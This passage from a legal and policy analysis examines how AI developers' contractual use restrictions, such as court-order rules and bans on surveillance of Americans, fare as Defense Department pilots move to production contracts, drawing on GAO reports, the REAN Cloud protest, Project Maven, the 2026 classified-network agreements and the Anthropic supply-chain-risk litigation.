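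The wording may also need to change as more offices use the model. An article that binds "the Command" would not bind other offices that can order under the production agreement. Axios reported that OpenAI would need a contract modification to serve the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a production agreement open to the whole department could include it unless the parties repeated that restriction.

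In a new FAR contract, the developer has to renegotiate the article. It has the best chance of keeping it in a commercial purchase, where the developer's customary licence is the starting point. Before the pilot ends, a developer that expects this route should copy the court-order rule from the prototype agreement into the licence it offers all its government customers. If the department holds a competition and the solicitation requires "any lawful use", the developer has to bid without the article or not bid.

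Under section 4022, the department may make a follow-on award as either a production OT or a FAR contract. The follow-on clause should therefore cover "any follow-on contract or transaction". If it mentions only a production OT, the department could drop the article by choosing a FAR contract, even without a new competition.

If the department buys the model through an integrator, the article no longer applies unless the developer puts it in its agreement with the integrator and the integrator gets it into its own contract with the department. The developer could try to avoid this by wording the article in the prototype agreement to cover the department's use of the model under any contract. Officials would probably resist a promise that covers purchases they have not yet planned.

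Section 4022 creates another way for an integrator to obtain the model. A prototype agreement may allow the department to hand the prototype to another contractor as government-furnished equipment, meaning property the government lends or gives to a company for its work. The developer might then have no contract with the company running its model. The department has this option only if the agreement includes it, so the developer can strike it out or require every recipient to accept the same restrictions.

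The terms that make the article enforceable may not travel with it:

| Prototype term | Production OT | New FAR contract | Purchase through an integrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court order before tracking U.S. persons | Carries over if the follow-on clause requires it; otherwise the parties renegotiate it | The parties renegotiate it, or the developer's licence supplies it | Disappears for the department unless the integrator's contract repeats it |
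| Inspector's access to logs | Same | The parties renegotiate it, because the usual rules keep government data from the developer | Disappears unless both the department and the integrator agree |
| Developer's right to suspend an account | Same | Usually disappears, because the contractor must keep performing during a dispute | The developer can negotiate a right to suspend the integrator's access |

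A developer that wins the argument over the court-order rule can therefore still lose the means to enforce it, so it should ask for the three terms together.

A restriction already in force is safest if the prototype agreement is extended, since neither side can normally remove it alone. But the department can demand its removal as a condition of an extension or expansion, and Anthropic refused to sign when it faced that demand.

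### What GAO found about defense prototypes

GAO's September 2025 study is the most detailed public evidence on what happens after a prototype OT. Its auditors analyzed federal procurement records for fiscal years 2021 to 2024 and compared them with the department's reports to Congress. They also selected 18 weapon development efforts that had used prototype OTs, read the plans and agreements for each, and interviewed the officials in charge. Eight were in Army air and missile defense, four in Army long-range weapons, and six in space systems.

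In fiscal year 2024, the department obligated over $16 billion through prototype OTs and $2 billion through production OTs. The ratio of these amounts doesn't measure how much prototype spending leads to production, because production spending in a given year mostly pays for the results of earlier prototypes, and the $2 billion excludes everything the department produced under FAR contracts.

The 18 efforts show where some of the rest goes:

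| Planned path | Number of efforts |
|---|---|
| FAR contracts, without using the follow-on authority | 10 |
| Follow-on production, by OT or FAR contract | 2 |
| Prototype OTs only | 2 |
| Not yet decided | 4 |

Officials on the ten FAR efforts generally planned more development and testing before production. The Army had already cancelled one of the four undecided efforts, a long-range howitzer, because the upgraded gun could not withstand repeated firing.

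The two efforts that planned to use only prototype OTs, both at the Space Development Agency, are a precedent for AI. The agency's satellites last about five years, and it replaces each generation with a better one. It buys each generation under new prototype OTs, so it never moves to a production award. Developers replace AI models much faster. If the department bought models the same way, a developer would have to defend its safety terms with every new generation but would also get regular chances to improve them.

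#### Why officials chose standard contracts

Officials told GAO that FAR contracts protect the government by default. For example, the government can end a FAR contract on its own, but the contractor generally cannot. Some OTs let either side withdraw, which bears directly on safety terms. A developer may want an OT so it can negotiate a right to leave, while an official may prefer a FAR contract because the developer generally can't leave.

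Cost was another concern. FAR contracts for noncommercial work can require a company to follow federal cost accounting standards and explain its prices in detail. One official who had signed a production OT thought the government would have got a better deal under the FAR. Some Army officials wanted production OTs, but their leaders told them the efforts were too expensive for that type of agreement.

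Some offices lacked the experienced staff to handle production OTs, and one part of the department had turned down requests for them because of this. An agreements officer has to decide which protections an OT needs, and an overstretched officer may find it easier to use a standard contract than to negotiate a developer's unusual safety terms, such as a clause on model updates.

The move to the FAR caused only minor difficulties for most of these efforts. Two Army efforts had trouble because their nontraditional suppliers were not ready for the government's cost accounting requirements, which delayed one effort by two to three months. A developer selling a commercial model at a fixed price should avoid most of these problems, because the strictest cost rules apply to noncommercial contracts.

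#### How far the findings apply to AI

GAO chose these 18 efforts from parts of the department that used OTs heavily, and it warned that they do not represent defense programs in general. The efforts involve missiles, artillery and satellites, which need factories, spare parts and years of testing. GAO did not study restrictions on use, access to logs or control of updates, so its count does not show how often such terms carry over into production.

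Frontier AI may be more likely than these weapons to reach a production OT. Officials considered production OTs better suited to existing commercial products and nontraditional suppliers, and GAO found that the department had mostly used its high-value production OTs to buy software, information technology or equipment adapted from commercial products. But officials could also easily buy a finished chatbot under the FAR's commercial rules. The ten-in-eighteen figure is a reason for an AI developer to prepare for a FAR contract, but it does not predict that the developer will get one.

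A production OT does not guarantee much revenue either. The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production OT worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets, then cut the program back. By April 2025, the Army had obligated about $1.4 billion, or 6 percent of the original ceiling. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), the first two versions did not meet soldiers' needs, and nearly 10,000 units will go into storage. A developer that gives up a safety term to win a production award could lose that term permanently and still earn far less than the award's ceiling.

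#### The missing records

The department cannot tell how many prototype OTs lead to production. It tracks production OTs in the federal procurement database but has no systematic way to identify FAR contracts that resulted from prototypes. For its fiscal year 2023 report to Congress, it asked officials to list such contracts by hand. They listed 48, but GAO found that only seven were FAR production contracts; most of the others were OTs. Officials said they had accidentally left a field out of the data request, which may have caused some of the errors.

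GAO recommended that the department track these FAR contracts systematically. It also recommended that the department report accurately which companies do the work when it awards an OT through a consortium, a group of companies and institutions that shares one agreement. The department agreed with both recommendations, but GAO still lists them as open.

Better tracking would help outsiders follow an AI pilot into production. They could find the production contract and ask for its text, as The Intercept did with the 2025 agreements, but the database would not show whether a surveillance ban had carried over from the pilot.

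Department officials may not know much more, because when GAO reviewed the department's policies in 2026, they did not require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases. The contracting officer for a production award might never hear which audit procedure worked in the pilot, or why the parties agreed to it. The department has agreed to change those policies. Until it does, a developer should keep its own record of how each safety term worked, especially any term that officials wrongly feared would cause delays.

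### REAN Cloud and the limits of a follow-on award

An Army cloud deal shows how quickly a pilot can outgrow its original terms. In January 2017, damage to some servers worried U.S. Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies for the military. The command wanted to shift its software to a commercial cloud. The Pentagon's innovation unit published a call for ideas that combined this need with those of two other defense offices, and 21 companies answered. The command chose REAN Cloud, a Virginia company. GAO's *Oracle America, Inc* (2018), a decision on a rival's protest, records what followed:

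| Date | Step | Value |
|---|---|---|
| May 23, 2017 | Prototype OT to move up to six applications | $2,426,799 |
| August 29, 2017 | Modification adds "enclaves", groups of connected applications | $8,993,082 in total |
| February 1, 2018 | Production OT, which other defense offices can also use | Up to $950 million |
| February 2, 2018 | First production order | $14,121,976 |
| March 2018 | The department tells officials to limit the work | $65 million |
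| May 31, 2018 | GAO upholds Oracle's protest | |

The production ceiling was about 106 times the value of the enlarged prototype:

$950,000,000 ÷ $8,993,082 ≈ 106.

GAO let Oracle protest even though the company had not answered the original call, because the call had described something quite different from what the command wanted. For example, it asked for mapping and data analysis tools that the command did not need. Oracle argued that it would have competed if it had known about the real project and the possible production award.

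Oracle argued that moving software to a commercial cloud was an ordinary service, not a prototype. GAO disagreed because the Defense Department's guide counted pilots and new defense uses of commercial technology as prototypes. Congress later wrote similar language into section 4022, which is why a widely used chatbot can qualify as a prototype.

GAO upheld the protest on two grounds. The first was that REAN's prototype agreement did not provide for follow-on production. The Army pointed to its general call, which had advertised "possible follow-on production", but GAO held that the provision had to be in the agreement itself.

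GAO also found that REAN had not finished the prototype. The Army said the company had completed the original six applications and that only completed work would go into production. GAO replied that the August modification had made the enclaves part of the prototype project, so REAN had to complete them too.

GAO recommended that the Army terminate the production OT. If the Army still needed the service, it could hold a competition, justify an award without one, or check whether it could use its OT authority properly. A developer with strong safety terms in a production OT would lose them if a rival's protest ended the award, and the replacement solicitation might require developers to permit "any lawful use".

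#### What has changed since 2018

The first ground might fail today. In 2022, Congress allowed follow-on awards even if the request for proposals had not mentioned them. In 2024, it added that the department may make a production award separately "with respect to" a prototype agreement. That wording appears to let the department make the award even if the prototype agreement has no follow-on clause.

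This change weakens developers' bargaining position. After the REAN decision, an official who wanted the option of production had to put a follow-on clause in the prototype agreement, and the developer could ask for its safety terms in that clause. If the department no longer needs the clause, the developer has to raise those terms itself and offer something in return.

The second ground looks stronger. Congress has relaxed the completion rule for consortia, so one finished project can go into production while others continue, but the original rule probably still applies to a single company's agreement. Under GAO's reasoning, OpenAI's February 2026 expansion to classified networks became part of its prototype project, so the department might have to wait for that work to succeed before making a follow-on award without competition.

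#### Who could change the deal

In March 2018, after Oracle protested, senior officials directed the Army to cut the production ceiling from $950 million to $65 million and limited the work to Transportation Command. But under the production OT, both parties had to sign any change that was more than minor and administrative. GAO noted that the ceiling legally stayed at $950 million and that the Army could only decide to order less.

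The same kind of clause can protect a restriction on use. A new defense secretary could tell officials to stop honoring a surveillance ban, but the ban would remain in the agreement until the developer signed a modification removing it. The developer would still have to discover and prove any breach.

REAN's work also moved toward more sensitive data. The command had not considered classified software when it helped write the call for ideas, but the first production order covered both classified and unclassified systems. REAN was not yet certified to work in a classified environment. An AI developer may accept weak oversight terms for an unclassified pilot because the stakes are low. Its contract should let it renegotiate those terms if the work moves to classified networks, where it will find misuse much harder to detect.

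### Project Maven after Google

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Defense Department effort to use AI to analyse drone footage. Google, one of its suppliers, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. It could leave at the end of the contract without having to prove a breach or claim a right to terminate.

Google's departure kept its own technology out of the next phase but did not limit the companies that took over. Palantir now supplies the Maven Smart System, which combines military data and AI tools. A developer that leaves at the end of a pilot should expect the same result, since its restrictions apply only to its own model.

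By 2026, the Pentagon was using Anthropic's models under two arrangements, so two sets of terms could govern the same kind of work. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) attributed the models' wide use in the department to Anthropic's integration with Palantir. The department also used Anthropic's technology to analyse imagery and other intelligence data as part of the $200 million pilot program.

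The integrator can also offer other models, as it did for Maven users when the department moved work off Claude in 2026. The system stayed the same while the developer and its restrictions changed. A safety measure built into the system, such as a screen that requires a named officer to approve each target, might remain in place after a change of model. A developer would have to persuade the department to require the integrator to include such a measure, and the department could later drop the requirement.

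Google returned to this kind of work on much weaker terms. More than 600 employees urged its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, not to allow classified use of its AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). The company amended its contract anyway. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the deal included API access, which lets the department's software call Google's models directly (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). This could make misuse harder to see, because Google might receive a request from a military program without knowing who asked for it or why.

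eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* compared the dispute with the Maven revolt. The employees had less leverage this time. Fortune noted that Google could point to competitors that had accepted "any lawful purpose", and could argue that refusing carried serious legal and business risks. The company told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. In 2018 Google had given up one program, but by 2026 Anthropic's experience suggested that a company could lose far more by refusing.

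### The May 2026 agreements

On May 1, 2026, the department announced that eight companies would deploy their technology on its classified networks. It added Oracle a few hours after the others (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The networks include Impact Level 6, which handles information classified up to secret, and the more restricted Impact Level 7.

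The Washington Examiner described the change as a move from particular military scenarios to everyday operations. The War Department's official announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists uses as broad as combining data and helping personnel make decisions. It also reports that over 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, in five months. A company official might be able to discuss each unusual request from a 500-person pilot, but at the scale of GenAI.mil, a developer needs automatic monitoring and clear rules.

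The announcement permits "lawful operational use" and mentions no other limits. The word "operational" could exclude some uses, such as research, but it does not obviously exclude surveillance or weapons. The companies may have negotiated restrictions that the department left out of the announcement. OpenAI had already published some of its restrictions in February and March.

The kind of contract the department used is also unclear. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) called the deals procurement contracts, while the department called them agreements. The difference matters because a FAR contract would normally require a company to keep supplying its model during a dispute.

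For three of the companies, the May announcement seems to have built on existing deals. Biddle reported that the department reached follow-up agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI to bring the tools from their 2025 prototypes onto classified networks. OpenAI and Google both amended existing contracts to do this. If those amendments still govern the work, the models went into everyday use while still under prototype agreements. SpaceX presumably took over xAI's agreement when it absorbed the company. The other five companies, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, were not among the 2025 awardees, so they need some other contract.

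Several of these companies mainly sell chips or cloud services. If a developer's model reaches a classified network through Amazon's or Oracle's cloud, the cloud company's agreement may govern part of the model's use. The developer then has the same problem as one that sells through an integrator, and it should find out whether the cloud company has promised the department "lawful operational use" of everything it hosts.

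In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Warren (2026) asked for the full text of all eight agreements and whether their terms were identical. She also asked whether OpenAI's terms on May 1 still matched those of February 28, and whether the department had offered any company narrower language that it had refused to offer Anthropic. The comparison between February and May matters because contracts often contain a clause that replaces all earlier agreements on the same subject. If the May documents had one, a restriction from February would survive only if the parties repeated it.

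OpenAI's spokesperson told Biddle in September that the signed agreement reflected the company's restrictions, which is some evidence that they survived. Without the agreement's text, outsiders cannot check how the restrictions are worded or whether the means of enforcing them also survived.

OpenAI's prototype agreement runs until June 15, 2027. If the department wants to keep using OpenAI's models under a production award after that, the company will have to renegotiate its restrictions unless a follow-on clause already protects them. By then, the department will have several other models on the same networks.

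## What the government did when Anthropic refused new terms

A developer that insists on a restriction normally risks losing the sale. When Anthropic insisted on two restrictions in February 2026, the government barred it from federal work and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. Two courts have since reviewed these actions under different statutes and reached opposite results.

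### The talks and the deadline

The dispute began in fall 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, when Anthropic would not drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both bans were already in force when the department gave the company its Top Secret clearance.

Amodei and Under Secretary Michael negotiated from December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said on December 4 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. In a March memo, he described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, found no evidence that the company had sought any role beyond its usage policy. Offering exceptions would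 have made the policy more flexible, but it also helped the department portray the policy as a veto.

By January, both sides were arguing in public. Amodei published an essay that called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth said the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei and his colleagues on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He did not say the models were unsafe or insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses".

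Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. He suggested that the government could instead make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to put defense orders ahead of other work.

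The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they treat Claude as both too dangerous to use and too important to lose. The second, a compulsory order, is the greater threat to a developer's safety terms. A company that loses a customer has still kept its model out of the uses it objects to, but a company under a compulsory order might have to supply the model for those uses, even if its contract gave it a right to leave. It is uncertain whether the Act lets the government rewrite a product's terms this way, and the government did not try.

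Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

### The February 27 orders

In a social media post at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help.

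A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also ordered that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Yet Anthropic had to keep serving the department for up to six months.

The order to contractors had the widest reach. A company that sold boots to the Army and used Claude to answer customers' emails would have had to stop doing one or the other. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized this order.

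The General Services Administration also suspended Anthropic's models on its USAi service the same day. The Treasury ended its use of Claude within a week, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

Over 100 businesses also contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the orders, if they stood, would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". That loss would far exceed the ceiling of its prototype agreement, so a developer could greatly underestimate its risk if it measures that risk by the value of the contract.

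Most of the predicted losses had not happened by March 26, when Lin temporarily blocked the orders. The government later pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen. Lin gave the increase little weight because her injunction had been protecting the company. A smaller developer might not have survived long enough to get an injunction.

### The March designations

Michael wrote the formal justification, a four-page risk memo, on March 2, the first business day after Hegseth posted the announcement. He argued that the risk had increased "when Anthropic insisted on terms of service" that constrained the department more than the law did, and again when the company became more hostile in the press. He also cited Anthropic's question about a military operation. He warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a war, although it had no way to change a deployed model.

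Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5, the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about September 1. The order also applied to defense contractors' work for the department.

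Hegseth relied on section 3252 of title 10 and section 4713 of title 41, which both let the government exclude a supplier. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers, in September 2025.

### How the two statutes define supply chain risk

In 2010, Congress passed what became section 3252 because it worried that a global technology industry left the department's systems open to attack. Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and other agencies can use it too. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explained that a company excluded under section 4713 has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington for review. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts.

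| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" the system | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| What the government can protect | The department's national security systems | Information technology that an agency buys, including cloud services |
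| Finding required | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the company | The statute does not require advance notice | The company normally gets notice and 30 days to respond, but the agency can delay this for urgent national security reasons |
| Where the company can sue | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit |

Suppose a developer trains its next model to refuse requests to profile Americans, and tells the department. It would be hard to describe this developer as an adversary subverting a military system. But the developer is a "person", and it has changed how its product operates, so the department could say it manipulated the product.

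The developer could reply that "manipulate" appears in a list with sabotage and malicious functions, and that a word in a list usually takes some of its meaning from the others. On that reading, manipulation would have to be hidden or hostile, so an announced refusal would not count.

### Judge Lin's ruling

On August 27, 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The parties mainly disputed the third point. Lin relied on the timing of the orders, which came one day after Amodei's public refusal, and on what officials had said. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance",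 and Michael had cited the company's statements to the press as a reason for distrust.

The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because the restrictions had been in place for two years and no supply chain risk appeared in the record until the dispute became public.

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, because it gave the company no notice of its concerns or chance to answer them before barring it. A hearing could have changed the outcome, because Michael's main concern was that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, and Anthropic could have corrected this mistake before Hegseth signed anything.

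Her reading of section 3252 matters most for contract terms. She held that the statute "is directed at covert acts or hacks" and does not cover an open disagreement over a contract. Under that reading, a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on a term, even if the department stops trusting it.

The department had also broken its own procedures. Hegseth wrote that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but the record did not show that anyone had considered them. The department's rules required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote it.

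Lin thought the official reasons looked like a pretext. In April, White House officials had discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model, and news reports said the Defense Department's own National Security Agency had begun using it. The government offered no evidence to explain why it would work this closely with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

The ruling has limits. Lin rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken only temporary steps or none. She also stressed that the department was free to choose another AI vendor and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

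In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, had filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case. The department needs to know what its tools will do, but it could have dealt with this uncertainty by buying another model.

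The government had a better argument about subcontractors, which was that ending its own contracts would not keep Claude out of other companies' products. Lin answered that Michael's memo never mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies. But the rule she cited exempts commercially available off-the-shelf items, which might include some versions of Claude. The department could still have asked each prime contractor to remove the model, though that would have been slower.

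### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more cautious, and on April 8 it refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. The law firm Jones Walker noted that the judges acknowledged "novel and difficult questions" and asked whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

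The April order also described Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the exclusion, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges therefore knew that a contract dispute had led to the exclusion when they decided whether the statute allowed it.

By the May 19 hearing, the argument had moved away from the idea that Anthropic could switch Claude off. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas set the "kill switch" aside and said the department would still worry about an unpredictable model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested the main issue was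 trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, held that the department "had ample support" for finding that Claude's continued presence in its systems was a risk the statute covers, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority read section 4713 to mean that a developer that shapes its model's behavior can be manipulating the model even without a bad motive. They also found no constitutional violation and considered it Hegseth's responsibility to balance the risks of new technology.

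This reasoning fits how language models work. A developer decides during training what a model should refuse, and no test can cover every request a soldier might make. If the developer strongly objects to some military uses, the department can reasonably worry that those objections will influence the next version of the model. An unexpected refusal in the middle of an operation would be a problem for the commander even if the developer meant well.

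But the same reasoning applies to every AI developer. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the difference was how much officials trusted Anthropic. If distrust is enough, the statute barely limits which developers a defense secretary may exclude. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling and argued that Congress's own words point to different threats.

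Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, the panel's critic of Hegseth's decision at the May hearing, dissented. Her dissent seems to have been mainly about the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which she presumably read narrowly enough to exclude Anthropic. Her opinion has no legal force for now, but the full court could adopt a similar reading if it rehears the case.

### What the rulings mean for an ordinary use restriction

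The government says the two results are compatible. It told the appeals court in September that the designations were "distinct agency actions" under different statutes, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The different statutes explain the different readings of "supply chain risk". The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile, because both courts examined much the same events. They may differ partly because Lin was also judging Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which went much further than the exclusion before the D.C. Circuit.

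A developer might offer a model on the condition that the department not use it to profile Americans without a court order. Under Lin's ruling, the department can reject the condition and buy from someone else, but it cannot use section 3252 to treat the condition as evidence that the developer is an adversary. Before barring a domestic company as a security risk, the department must normally explain its reasons and let the company respond.

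The First Amendment part of the ruling mainly helps developers that speak publicly. A developer that negotiated in private and was then excluded would have little public speech to point to, so it would depend more on the statute and due process.

After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the department could respond to the same condition by excluding the developer under section 4713. It would have to conclude that the developer might build its objections into the model, and the developer's good intentions would not be a complete defense. The ruling does not make every use restriction a supply chain risk, because the judges were reviewing one decision, after months of dispute, and left much of the judgment to Hegseth. But it lets the department credibly threaten exclusion in any negotiation. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision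 Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors.

Under this reading, the technical control that lets a developer block prohibited uses could also strengthen the case for excluding that developer. If the department lost trust in OpenAI, for example, it could cite the filters the company runs around its hosted models as a direct way to manipulate a product in use.

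Accepting the department's terms might not remove the risk either. The government argued in the California case that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms on February 27 would not have prevented the sanctions.

No contract clause can take away a defense secretary's power under either statute, but a developer can make that power harder to use against it. An agreed list of refusals and a testing period for each update would weaken the argument that the developer might secretly change the model. The developer could also ask for notice and a meeting of senior officials before the department starts an exclusion, although the department could probably bypass this in an emergency.

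Lin rejected the idea that Anthropic might turn to sabotage, relying on months of respectful emails and on Amodei's offers to help with a transition. A developer should put its reasons and offers in writing and assume that a judge may read them.

When a developer sells through integrators, a cautious partner may also stop using its products more broadly than the law requires. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Blank Rome, suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A developer could negotiate a clause limiting any exclusion to the partner's use of the model in the affected government work, so that the partner's commercial use continues.

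### Where the dispute stood in December 2026

The two lawsuits left the government's four main actions in different positions.

| Government action | Latest court result |
|---|---|
| Trump's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic's products | Lin ruled on August 27 that agencies could not carry it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Lin found it unlawful |
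| Designation under section 3252 | Lin found it unlawful |
| Exclusion under section 4713 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it on September 25 |

Anthropic's victory in California therefore did not restore its defense business, because the section 4713 exclusion remained.

The department had meanwhile moved most of its classified work to other models. In September, Vincent reported that the department was ready to move the rest by October, about a month after the original deadline. The delay suggests that Claude was hard to remove, even for a determined customer. That difficulty had given Anthropic some leverage in the negotiations, but not enough to keep its terms.

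Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's. The first argument is slightly overstated, since section 4713 still requires written findings, but that requirement did not stop an exclusion that began with a contract dispute.

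Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing might not change the result. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December.

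The California rulings could also change on appeal. The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Any appeal from her August decision would go to the same court.

If Anthropic wins in both courts, it will be able to compete for defense work again. But the department will not have to buy Claude, and it can require any new contract to allow "any lawful use."
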